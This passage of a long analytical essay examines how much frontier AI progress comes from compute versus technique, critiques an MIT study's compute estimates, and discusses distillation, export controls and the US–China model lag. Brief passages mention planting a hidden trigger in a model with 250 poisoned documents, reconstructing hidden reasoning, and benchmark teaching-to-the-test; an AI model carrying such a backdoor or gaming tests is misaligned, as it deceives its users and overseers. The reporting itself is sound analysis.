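Technique mattered much more below the frontier. The compute that major developers needed to reach a score of about 15 percent fell 50-fold, with company methods and shared progress contributing about equally. But that comparison ends with Nvidia's Minitron 4B, a cut-down version of a 15-billion-parameter model, retrained on the larger model's outputs. The study's compute figure matches the retraining alone. Training the larger model took roughly 300 times as much compute, so a follower without such a model could not have achieved the same reduction.

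### Checking the frontier result

The frontier result is easier to check by comparing two models. From Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, the score rose from 30.2 to 84.6 percent, or 2.5 in log-odds. Training compute rose from 10^23.9 to 10^27.6 FLOP. At 0.789 log-odds per tenfold increase, compute alone accounts for a gain of 2.9, more than the whole rise. Shared progress added another 0.7 and company methods 0.3. The total roughly matches the observed rise only after a penalty of 1.3 for GPT-4.5's inefficiency by OpenAI's standards.

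OpenAI never published GPT-4.5's compute. The study's figure of 4 × 10^27 FLOP comes from estimates on the website LifeArchitect.ai, which the researchers acknowledged are very uncertain. The figure is almost certainly too high. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates that OpenAI used 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations a second in the usual 16-bit format, so even 100,000 of them running at peak speed for 165 days would reach only 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP. At a more realistic 35 percent of peak speed, Epoch's ranges imply about 1 to 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

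Other published estimates are far lower. The blogger tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, puts GPT-4.5 at ten times GPT-4's compute, or 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI's list of large models gives 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, but the group seems to have inferred that number from benchmark scores. That method assumes GPT-4.5 was about as efficient as other models, so the estimate is a poor test of its efficiency.

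Mertens and colleagues also repeated their analysis without the 16 models whose compute came from LifeArchitect.ai. The best remaining model was DeepSeek-V3, with a score of 73.2 percent and, by their figure, 10^25.8 FLOP. Compute then explains 1.5 of the rise since Llama 2 70B. (Their table gives the total rise as 2.5, but the scores in it imply 1.8.) That looks like a strong confirmation, except that the compute figure is what the formula gives for all of DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters. The model uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. With those, its 14.8 trillion training tokens took

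6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

which fits with its absence from Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25.

| Model compared with Llama 2 70B | Training compute (FLOP) | Compute's contribution (log-odds) | Share of the rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, the study's figure | 4 × 10^27 | 2.9 | 115% |
| GPT-4.5, middle estimate | 2.5 × 10^26 | 2.0 | 78% |
| GPT-4.5, low estimate | 6.4 × 10^25 | 1.5 | 59% |
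| DeepSeek-V3, the study's figure | 6 × 10^25 | 1.5 | 81% |
| DeepSeek-V3, parameters in use only | 3.3 × 10^24 | 0.5 | 26% |

Under a more plausible estimate, compute still accounts for most of GPT-4.5's improvement, but most of DeepSeek-V3's improvement over Llama 2 70B came from something else. For the same reason, DeepSeek's modest company factor of 2.3 is probably too low.

These calculations keep the slope, β, at 0.789, although correcting the data would change it. In the study, β was only 0.467 among the major developers' larger models, and using that value would cut the three GPT-4.5 shares to 68, 46 and 35 percent. But overestimates of the largest models' compute would make the slope look too flat, so the true value may lie between the two.

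The study's starting point, Llama 2 70B, is also strange, because Meta released it in July 2023, four months after GPT-4, which was a better model trained with about 25 times as much compute. By the study's figures, compute grew 5,000-fold from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, whereas it probably grew about tenfold from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5.

The researchers' other checks hold up better. Different shapes for the score curve, quarterly periods and a smooth time trend all gave similar results. They found no significant change in β over time. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, compute's share at the frontier was about 75 percent, and the gap between efficient and inefficient models from the same companies widened to 186-fold. All these checks use the same compute figures, so none of them would reveal an error in those figures.

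### What a company effect contains

A company effect includes anything that lifts a company's scores above what its compute predicts, such as better data, training on the outputs of a larger "teacher" model, or training aimed at the kind of question in the test. It also includes gains from public methods that other companies haven't adopted, so it is not a measure of secrets.

Microsoft's best-known small models, the Phi series, learned largely from textbook-like material written by larger models, and the compute used for those larger models isn't counted. That omission alone can produce a large compute factor. DistilBERT, an early example of distillation, kept 97 percent of its teacher's ability with 3 percent of the training compute, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Microsoft described the Phi approach in papers and released the weights, so a compute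 factor of 60 hardly means that rivals were 60 times worse off because they lacked secret information.

The estimate can also miss secrets. Each company has one fixed value for the whole period, so a method that a developer found in 2024 counts mostly as a feature of its later models. If several leading developers independently found the same method and none published it, it may count as shared progress. The study also leaves out ten reasoning models, including o1, because the researchers had no figures for the compute they use while reasoning. When the researchers included these models, frontier progress depended less on scale, though scale was still the largest factor.

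Percentages of this kind also depend on how much each cause varies among the models compared. In these data, a model at the 95th percentile used 1,321 times as much compute as one at the 5th, so compute was bound to explain much of the difference in results. If every leading developer used the same amount of compute, it would explain none of the differences between them, and technique would explain nearly all. That would not mean compute had become less useful.

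### The case for technique

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the strongest claim for technique in 2024, when he predicted in Situational Awareness that within a few years algorithmic breakthroughs would "matter more than a 10x or 100x larger cluster". He expected developers to run short of training text, after which more compute would not help without new methods such as reinforcement learning and synthetic data. He thought followers had kept up until then because nearly everything was public, and that this would change now that the leading companies had stopped publishing.

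He based his numbers on the trend in training efficiency. He estimated that efficiency improves by about half an order of magnitude a year, or a factor of 3.2, and that these gains are roughly as important as the growth in compute. At that rate, a developer needs two years of progress that nobody else shares to gain a factor of 10 in efficiency, and four years to gain a factor of 100.

The best-known estimate of the trend is similar. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) used more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, or fell by a factor of 2.8 a year. The 95 percent range was five to 14 months. They also found that growth in compute contributed more to performance than better methods did.

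Anson Ho has since become less sure of the number. In the essay on software progress, he concedes that the study wrongly assumed all developers were equally efficient at any given time, and that the true rate might therefore be up to nine times slower. But newer studies point to faster progress. His best guess for 2026, counting all stages of training, is a factor of 10 a year, and he thinks anything from 2 to 50 is plausible.

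Aschenbrenner was right that reinforcement learning would matter. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that the methods behind reasoning models let a developer cut the compute for learning from text about tenfold with no loss of performance. OpenAI's GPT-5 beat GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, such as coding, with less training compute. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times GPT-4's compute. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that compute alone drives the frontier, and a study that leaves out reasoning models doesn't measure this kind of progress.

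xAI tried the opposite approach with Grok 4. The model learned from more data than any before it but was not clearly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Andrew Lohn, of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thought xAI had "tried to brute force their way to a result". Still, brute force brought xAI roughly level with companies that probably had better methods, which is more than a follower without the chips could have managed.

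### Where the progress came from

An estimate of how fast methods improve doesn't measure how widely those methods are known. If most of the gains came from published ideas, technique could be as powerful as Aschenbrenner thought and secrecy could still matter little.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to identify the improvements behind the eight-month trend, which together amount to a factor of about 22,000. They trained small models with and without well-known improvements and found that most saved less than half the compute. All the changes they tested, including the switch to the Transformer, gave a combined factor of 7.9, compared with the 21.7 predicted by multiplying their separate effects. A follower that adopts a rival's techniques may also gain less than their separate effects suggest, because some of them fix the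 same problem.

Most of the missing progress, they think, came from methods that save more as models grow. Suppose that as compute C increases, the part of the loss that training can remove falls in proportion to C^(−a) with an old design and C^(−b) with a new one, where b is larger than a. The factor by which the new design saves compute is then

f(C) = k × C^(1 − a/b)

where k is a constant. If a and b are equal, the saving is the same at every size. If b is larger, it keeps growing. The Transformer did show this pattern when they compared it with the LSTM, the older design that it replaced. It saved a factor of 6.3 at 10^15 FLOP and 26 at 3 × 10^16, on Epoch AI's reading of the results, so the saving grew about 2.6 times with each tenfold increase in compute.

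Extended to the scale of 2023, the measurements imply a 3,360-fold total gain. Two changes account for 88 percent of it on a logarithmic scale: the Transformer, which Google published in 2017, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text, which DeepMind published in 2022. On this account, the biggest improvements in technique were available to everyone, and developers with enough chips to exploit them benefited most.

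The extrapolation is bold, because the largest models in the experiments had 29 million parameters and the conclusions reach about five orders of magnitude beyond the compute that the LSTMs used. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which estimated a several-fold yearly gain, also raised the possibility that progress is faster at larger scale but had too little data to test it.

Better data may explain much of the rest. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argued that better data explains most of what people call algorithmic progress, though he saw signs that true algorithmic changes were starting to contribute more. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models on every combination of seven public recipes and seven public text collections from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, newer data reduced the compute needed by a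 factor of 12.0, and newer recipes by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so a recipe didn't need its own data to work, at least at this size. Raffel's worry about dependence between stages also covers post-training, which Patel and Han did not test. They warned that filtering may matter less for large models, and that much work on recipes goes into keeping large runs stable, which an experiment on small models can't measure.

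If data matters this much, secrecy protects some advantages better than others. Companies spend billions of dollars on examples written by experts, but a competitor can recover part of the benefit by training on a model's answers. It can't learn a technique for keeping a large training run stable this way, because the answers don't reveal it.

Engineering for a particular cluster also stays private, but its benefits are limited. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a blog post from February 2026, points out that chip utilisation cannot exceed 100 percent, and that much of this work only stops utilisation from falling as clusters grow. Its author, who admits to having no experience training language models, guesses that improvements to the core learning method since 2018, apart from the Transformer itself, are worth less than a factor of 10. The post tests this on nanochat, a public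 project that matches GPT-2 for $73 instead of about $43,000. That 600-fold saving could combine factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning methods, 2.5 from engineering and 8 from data. These factors are guesses chosen to fit the total, but all the methods in nanochat are public.

### What a secret is worth, and to whom

A leader's advantage from technique depends on how fast methods improve and how long followers take to acquire them. If efficiency improves by a factor g each year and followers are L months behind in technique, they need

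g^(L / 12)

times the leader's compute.

| Months behind in technique | Efficiency doubles every eight months | Efficiency grows tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.6 |
| 24 | 8 | 100 |

DeepSeek took four months to match the o1 preview, and a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*. Delays like these imply that a leader's unpublished methods multiply its efficiency by about 1.5 to 5. That range could be too low, since it comes from methods that others managed to copy. The hundredfold advantage Aschenbrenner describes would take about four years of near-perfect secrecy at his own rate of progress, or two years if efficiency grows tenfold a year.

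How much a factor of 3 in compute matters depends on how much compute a rival can get. If a leader spends $200 million on a training run of 10^26 FLOP, a rival without the secret method has to spend $400 million more to get the same score, which several companies could afford. A rival limited to 10^25 FLOP by its budget or by export controls on chips would need 30 times the compute it has to match the leader, or 10 times if it learned the method.

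In the MIT equation, the secret adds 0.789 × log₁₀(3), or 0.38, to the log-odds of either company, which would raise a score of 50 percent to 59. The rich rival could have gained those nine points by using more compute, but the follower could get them only from the secret. Both sides of the dispute can therefore be right. Among companies that can all afford enormous runs, compute decides most of the ranking, and a secret mainly changes how much they spend. For a follower short of chips, a leaked method may be the only practical way to improve. Cottier's finding that a lack of compute held back GPT-3's imitators more than a lack of information is compatible with this, since little about GPT-3's method was secret for long.

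A follower with less compute benefits less from methods whose gains grow with scale. If the pattern from the small Transformer experiments held, such a method would save the leader 2.6 times as much as it would save a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute.

Methods whose benefits depend on scale are hard to find without a lot of compute. Alex Paino, who worked on GPT-4.5, has described many ideas that look good at small scale and fail at large scale, and Gundlach and colleagues point out that a valuable idea may also look poor in a small test. Developers therefore spend heavily on experiments, and Denain and Wu, of Epoch AI, describe the final training run as only the last step of a long exploration. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and training in 2024, so a good part of what looks like an advantage in technique comes from the company's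 earlier spending on compute. A follower that can't afford those experiments could save a great deal of money if someone at a leading developer told it which ideas still worked at full scale.

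## How secrecy affects the gap between countries

Chinese developers have far fewer chips than the leading American companies, so an unpublished method should be worth more to them than to a rich American rival. In late 2026, estimates of how far they trail range from three to nine months. The machine learning researcher Sebastian Raschka put the lag of the best Chinese open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 93 days on December 3, according to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 did as well on cybersecurity as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports an estimate that the gap could grow to nine months, but doesn't name the forecaster or give a method.

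### How to count the months

Most lags come from one calculation. For a model released on date D with a score of S, find T, the earliest date on which any closed model had scored at least S. Then

lag = D − T

yaroslavvb, in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, did this in June for every open-weight model that had beaten all earlier ones, and got lags from 2.2 to 9.8 months. Raschka uses a frozen version of an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, because the firm changes its tests too often for scores from different versions to be comparable.

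When Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, it was 64 days behind Claude Fable 5.1, the model it matched. A month later the lag was 93 days, although neither model had changed. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out, and then it drops.

The formula also measures only the time since the leader was at the follower's current level, which may be quite different from the time the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. If Anthropic released a vastly better model tomorrow, Kimi's lag would hardly change. On Raschka's frozen index, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 368 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 337. On the current version of the index, the scores are 65 and 47, which looks much worse for Moonshot, and Tom's Hardware notes that Chinese models do somewhat worse on the tests Artificial Analysis has added.

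The choice of test matters just as much. Several groups measured the lag of GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, and their estimates differ by a factor of two. The British figures below come from the *Frontier AI Trends Report* by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), and one of the American figures comes from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

| Test of GLM-5.2 | American model with a similar result | Lag (months) |
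|---|---|---|
| General index (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 |
| Short cybersecurity tasks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 |
| Broad set of tests (CAISI) | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 6 |
| Long cybersecurity exercises (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 7 |

Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding. But on a software engineering test that CAISI wrote itself to keep the answers out of the training data, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6. *How far behind are open models?* found the same pattern across 17 tests, with open-weight models trailing by roughly four to six months when the questions were public and eight to ten when they were private. Havard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, who got the same ranges for Chinese models, thinks their developers teach to the test, possibly unintentionally, according to Hindustan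 Times' *China is having another AI moment*. A buyer whose work is unlike any public test should probably expect the longer lag.

Most of these calculations compare open-weight models with closed ones, so they only roughly compare China with the United States. Alibaba keeps some of its largest models closed, and the American company Amazon has an open-weight model, Ergo, which was 175 days behind at its release by Raschka's count.

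None of the calculations includes models that nobody outside the company can use. If the leader holds a finished model back for a months and the follower holds its own back for b months, then

true lag = public lag + a − b

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* starts from Epoch AI's long-run average gap of seven months between US and Chinese AI. It adds about two months because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly. The two months are the writer's personal estimate. Outsiders rarely learn when a company finished a model, so the delays before release are also trade secrets.

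### What a follower country needs

A country that wants to match the frontier needs chips, people, data, technique and, if possible, access to the leader's models. China is weakest in chips. ChinaTalk cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that the top American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as their Chinese counterparts. The gap in computing power between the two countries as a whole is smaller. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China.

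At a conference in Beijing in January, Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company passing OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at less than 20 percent. Speakers cited limited computing power and American export controls as the main hurdles (The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*).

China is much better supplied with AI researchers than with money. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degree in China, and that more of them now stay. But the country's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, which limits how many experts they can pay to write training examples.

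Lack of data may explain why some companies distil and others don't. Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill* points out that the three companies Anthropic accused in February, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, are all independent developers that struggle to obtain good data. Followers can also wait for prices to fall. Specialist firms sell data sets and reinforcement learning environments (practice tasks with automatic grading) to leading developers at a premium, then offer many of them to more buyers at lower prices some months later.

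Chips, solutions from another company's model, and technique can replace one another, so their contributions don't simply add up. A developer with plenty of chips can let its model find good solutions by trial and error, while one with few chips has more reason to buy solutions from Claude. Technique helps both. Moonshot credits Kimi K3's gains to changes in its architecture and denies that they came from distillation.

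### Homegrown and borrowed progress

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide Chinese capability in two. The homegrown part comes from domestic computing, talent and data. The US-derived part comes from smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training environments, spying, returning researchers and the help that Chinese engineers get from American models in their daily work. They want American companies to slow down so that there is more time for safety work, and for that purpose they need to know how large the gap would be after a slowdown.

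Today's gap can't answer this, as a simple model shows. Measure progress in months of American progress at its present speed. Each month the leader advances by s and the follower by h through its own work, plus k × g by copying, where g is the gap. (A follower that is far behind has more to copy.) The gap stops changing when both advance equally, at

g = (s − h) / k

In an invented example, a follower that makes half its progress alone (h = 0.5, k = 1/14) settles seven months behind a leader running at full speed (s = 1). So does a follower that makes 90% of its progress alone (h = 0.9, k = 1/70). If the leader then slows to three-quarters speed, the first follower has less to copy and settles 3.5 months behind, while the second gains on the leader and passes it after about three years. Two followers with the same gap today can therefore call for opposite policies.

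IFP made the best-known attempt to separate the two parts. It used the past relation between computing power and capability to calculate that a 16-fold computing advantage should put the United States about 13 months ahead. It then estimated, partly from DeepSeek's published experiments with distilling R1, that distillation shortens that lead by about 6.5 months. ChinaTalk accepts this and concludes that China would be 13 to 14 months behind without any help from American progress.

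If computing power predicts a lag of 13 months and distillation shortens it by 6.5, the remaining 6.5 months almost exactly match the observed public lag. This would mean that published papers, hiring, spying and Chinese researchers' own ideas did not shorten the lag at all, unless other American advantages offset them. The estimate may therefore credit distillation with some of the effect of these other factors.

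People with a stake give higher estimates of the American lead. Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, estimated it at six to nine months and thought it would be around 18 months without distillation, in Freeman Spogli Institute's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*. Sasha Baker, who has the same job at OpenAI, guessed about six months and thought Chinese researchers would have very capable models even without distillation. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, strongly disagrees that losing access to American models would slow China much. Beren accepts that their outputs give a model an easy start in reasoning, but thinks most of the progress after that comes from other things.

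Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* questions whether withholding chips can maintain a lead, because the gap shrank from 12–14 months to two or three while the United States was tightening its controls. This is a problem for the view that computing power decides everything. But during the same years Chinese companies were renting chips abroad, smuggling them and training on the outputs of American models, so the gap might have shrunk because the controls didn't fully work. Chhabra thinks China might well be in the lead if there had been no controls.

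If each doubling of computing power adds the same number of months to a lead, IFP's figures imply 13 / log₂(16), or 3.25 months per doubling. American developers that gave up half their computing power would lose only about three months of their lead. ChinaTalk argues that holding finished models back for an extra six months would barely reduce their true lead, because Chinese developers would have to wait six months longer for something to copy. This argument holds only if Chinese developers depend mostly on copying American models.

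Politicians may want a larger lead regardless of the estimates. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough to slow down, and nobody had a clear answer.

### The test now under way

A US Commerce Department rule that took effect on November 19 could show which inputs matter most. It covers foreign data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to companies headquartered in China. Operators that already do so must obtain permission by February 17, 2027, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* cites IFP estimates that chips rented abroad supply nearly a quarter of China's AI computing power and smuggled chips another fifth.

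Meanwhile, American developers were improving their defences against distillation. Anthropic took measures in October, and OpenAI reported that its testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning had fallen from 54 percent to under 1 percent.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that losing distillation and losing rented chips should affect different stages of training. Companies use distillation mostly in post-training, so losing it should first weaken the updates released between flagship models. Losing rented chips should delay the flagship models themselves, which need large new training runs on text.

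| What Chinese progress mainly depends on | What should weaken first | Who should suffer most |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs of American models | Updates between flagships, especially in coding | Heavy distillers, even those with many chips |
| Foreign chips | New flagships | Companies that train in overseas data centres |
| Homegrown technique | Nothing much | No particular group |

Early news reports favour chips as the explanation for the gap. Z.ai's GLM-5.5, due in November, is late, and one of Reuters' sources thought the Commerce Department's rule could push it into 2027. A person familiar with Moonshot said its major releases, now about six months apart, could come more than a year apart if it lost all its overseas computing. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that the company's models would train more slowly. But GLM-5.5 was already behind schedule a week after the rule took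 effect, when existing suppliers still had almost three months to get permission, so the rule is unlikely to explain the whole delay. A company that has lost access to Claude would also rather blame its delays on the rule than on that loss.

The most obvious comparison can't separate the two explanations, because the same companies depend on both inputs. Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, thinks Moonshot and Alibaba rely more than others on overseas data centres, and these two companies also have the highest counts in Anthropic's September allegations. If both fall behind, either explanation will fit. ByteDance has a large stock of Nvidia chips and says it doesn't distil, so it should hold its position under either explanation.

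Updates to an existing model may be more informative because they don't require a new pretraining run. If Moonshot's next update to Kimi K3.1 closes less of the gap with American models than earlier updates did, the more likely cause is the loss of access to those models' outputs. But a chip shortage could have the same effect, because reinforcement learning takes a lot of computing.

Workarounds will make it even harder to tell how secrecy affects the gap between countries. Distillers can still train on the code and actions of American agents, and researchers have trained models to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. Middlemen might also rent computing in Japan or Kazakhstan, and China could let in many Nvidia H200 chips said to be in storage in Hong Kong.

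At 3.25 months per doubling, losing the rented quarter of China's computing would lengthen the lag by a little over one month, and losing the smuggled fifth as well would lengthen it by a total of almost three months. Losing distillation entirely would add 6.5 months. These estimates treat China as a single developer, though, and a start-up that trains mostly abroad could lose nearly all its computing. According to Mint's article, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai are likely to fare much worse than the conglomerates, because they are unprofitable and must keep releasing models to raise money.

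The effect of the chip rule may also weaken over time. The bank UBS estimates that Chinese firms could supply nearly 90 percent of the country's AI processors in 2028, up from 40 percent last year. Z.ai has already trained one large model, GLM-5, entirely on Huawei chips, according to AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*. Chan expects the gap to widen in the near term and China to become harder to restrict later.

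### Why fighters are harder to copy than models

A lag of six months is very short by the standards of military technology. Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argued in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) that advanced weapons have become much harder to imitate over the past century. Imperial Germany quickly learned to build battleships that rivalled Britain's. China had far better access to foreign information than Germany had, but it put its J-20 stealth fighter into service about 12 years after the American F-22 and had great trouble with the engines.

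They attribute this to complexity. A modern fighter has so many interacting parts that small errors in one can ruin the whole, and engineers discover most of these problems only by building and testing. An imitator therefore needs an industrial and scientific base suited to that kind of weapon, which ordinary civilian industry no longer provides. It also needs know-how that large organisations have built up over decades and mostly not written down. Stolen blueprints supply neither the base nor the know-how, so cyber-espionage helps less than people expect.

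Training a frontier model meets some of these conditions. Its stages affect one another, and only a few companies have learned from the faults that appear only on very large clusters. But Chinese developers already have a base to work from, because they use much the same software as American developers, read the same papers, and can hire from a large civilian industry. They can also test a new model in hours, whereas testing a stealth aircraft requires flying it past a radar.

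The greatest difference between frontier AI and fighter jets is access to the product. Air forces restrict access to their best fighters, while Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to their best models to the public, and customers can use each answer as a training example for another model.

Chips fit the theory far better. The Chinese memory maker CXMT has begun producing HBM3, a type of memory that South Korean firms were shipping in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable. SMIC, which makes Huawei's processors, still can't manufacture the most advanced chips, mostly because it struggles to get the tools. Gilli and Gilli's conditions predict slow imitation in chips but give little reason to expect it in AI models as long as leading companies sell them to the public. A model that its developer keeps in-house is more like a fighter jet that outsiders can't examine.

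### Armies, spies and export law

Chinese companies build most of the country's leading models for civilian use, but public agencies use them too. SCSP found documented state use of DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models, but only indirect ties to the state for MiniMax and Moonshot. Most of the government projects it lists date from 2025 and 2026.

Some security researchers have learned directly from American systems. In 2024 a group at Xidian University, working with a counterterrorism laboratory of the People's Armed Police, had OpenAI's InstructGPT write eight answers to each question, corrected the weak ones by hand and used the results to improve its own model, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*. Such improvements can spread to other countries through downloadable model weights, and nobody can revoke access to weights once they have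 been downloaded. Wildeford, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models*, cites a February 2026 study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, which found Russian military developers adapting Qwen and DeepSeek models to process intelligence on computers cut off from the internet.

A few months' lead may matter more in cyberwarfare than in most military uses. In a controlled test, Epoch AI had GLM-5.3 study Firefox security patches that had not yet reached users. The model built working attacks on six versions for about $1,000 each.

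Keeping a dangerous model off the market prevents rivals from training on its answers, but it also gives them a reason to steal it. Lohn made this argument to Congress's China commission in April about Anthropic's Mythos, which was then available only to selected organisations. Lohn said China would have to steal the model to find out what it could do, and added that companies with such models hold lists of thousands of unrepaired software flaws, which are worth stealing in their own right. The testimony gives no example of a stolen frontier model. Stealing a model is much harder than opening fake accounts to train on its answers, so withholding one probably reduces the number of people who can copy it but makes the most capable spies try harder.

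Lohn thinks China's motives are mixed. American companies are racing to build the most capable system, while Chinese companies seem to want models that are good enough to be used as widely as possible. Beijing blocks American AI services and discourages purchases of American chips, partly because it fears depending on technology that a rival could cut off or tamper with. Researchers have shown that as few as 250 documents in the training data can plant a hidden trigger in a model. A government worried about this might study a stolen model closely but hesitate to run its ministries on it.

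American export law covers knowledge as well as goods. The Export Administration Regulations apply to "technology", meaning information needed to develop, produce or use an item, and someone can export it by sending a file, giving a talk or answering a question by phone. Showing controlled technology to a foreign colleague inside the United States can count as an export to that person's country, unless the colleague is a permanent resident. The rules exempt published information, and fundamental research whose results the researchers are free to publish.

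Export law covers a trade secret until the company publishes it. In practice the rules have restricted little of the recipes for training language models, because most of that know-how is not on the list of technologies that need a licence for China. The main exception concerns companies on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which need a licence to receive almost any unpublished American technology. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, has been on the list since January 2025. That month the department also issued a rule on the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but in May it announced that it would withdraw the rule.

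An engineer who explains a training method to a Chinese developer that isn't on the list may well be breaking trade-secret law without breaking export law. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai expect American controls and sanctions to target models and algorithms more directly. Such controls would face the problem RAND found with secrets in general, because people can share methods in conversation, which customs officers can't inspect.

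### What comes back to the United States

American companies also use Chinese technology, usually by downloading it. Airbnb's chief executive said in October 2025 that the company relied a lot on Alibaba's Qwen because it was fast, cheap and good enough, according to Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models*. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* reports that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, defended itself against a cyberattack with Z.ai's GLM after safeguards on closed models blocked its requests for help. The article also reports that Chinese models' share of business use on the marketplace OpenRouter, counted in tokens, rose from 4.5 percent in early 2025 to 63 percent in July 2026.

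OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers looking for a good price, so its figures overstate how common Chinese models are. Token counts are also a poor measure of revenue. Closed models took 96 percent of revenue from models on OpenRouter between May and September 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Some American organisations avoid Chinese models altogether for legal or reputational reasons.

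Methods and training examples also spread this way, including DeepSeek's GRPO and the reasoning used to train Olmo 3. In *America's Open-Model Paradox*, the investment firm Sequoia finds it odd that terms of service forbid a law-abiding American start-up to train a competing model on Claude's answers, yet the start-up can download a Chinese model whose developer may have done so. Sequoia argues that distillation explains only part of China's strength but a meaningful share of its advantage over American open-weight models. If so, secrecy and restrictive terms hold back some American companies more than the Chinese ones they are meant to stop.

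Graham Webster of Stanford suggests in Transpacifica's *What if the US and China both have 'leads' in AI?* that each country is ahead for some users. A single estimate of the gap in months doesn't show this. Only the best American models can do some tasks, but Chinese developers better serve users who need to run a strong model on their own machines without anyone's permission.

American users can't count on continued access to Chinese models. In July Reuters reported that Chinese regulators were considering limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced models, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. Alibaba's largest Qwen 3.8 model has a licence that restricts commercial use, and Moonshot set stricter terms for Kimi K3 than for K2. When the White House hinted in July at banning Chinese models, 235 companies signed a letter within about a week opposing restrictions on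 open models.

### Countries and firms without large clusters

The United States and China have received about 82 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022. The lag between those two countries matters less to a hospital in Kenya or a ministry in Chile than which AI models it can download and run.

With the weights of a good model, a small organisation can keep private data on its own machines and adapt the model to its own language or trade. A common method, LoRA, leaves the original weights alone and learns a small correction to them. For a layer with weights W, it trains two narrow matrices, B and A, and uses

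W + BA

If W is 8,192 by 8,192 and the narrow side of B and A is 16, the organisation trains about 262,000 numbers for that layer, or 0.4 percent of the original 67 million. One high-end chip can finish this training in hours for a model of moderate size.

The best open-weight models are too large for most of the people allowed to use them to run on their own hardware. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, lists 64 or more AI chips in its setup for serving the model to customers. On the scale Mozilla used in September, the best open-weight model that fitted on one server scored ten points below the best overall, and the best that fitted on one chip scored 23 points below. Someone with a single chip is therefore much further behind than the four months usually cited for open-weight models. Users can avoid this by renting the large model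 by the token, but they then have to send their data to an outside provider.

Access to a model's weights also isn't enough to learn how to build the next model. None of the 16 notable open releases that Mozilla counted came with enough information about its data to meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI. Fully open recipes such as Olmo 3 and Apertus do include this information. A university with a few million dollars can use them to train a respectable model, learn how the work is done and check what went into the data. It will still lack experience with very large training runs, and it won't benefit from methods that help only at that scale.

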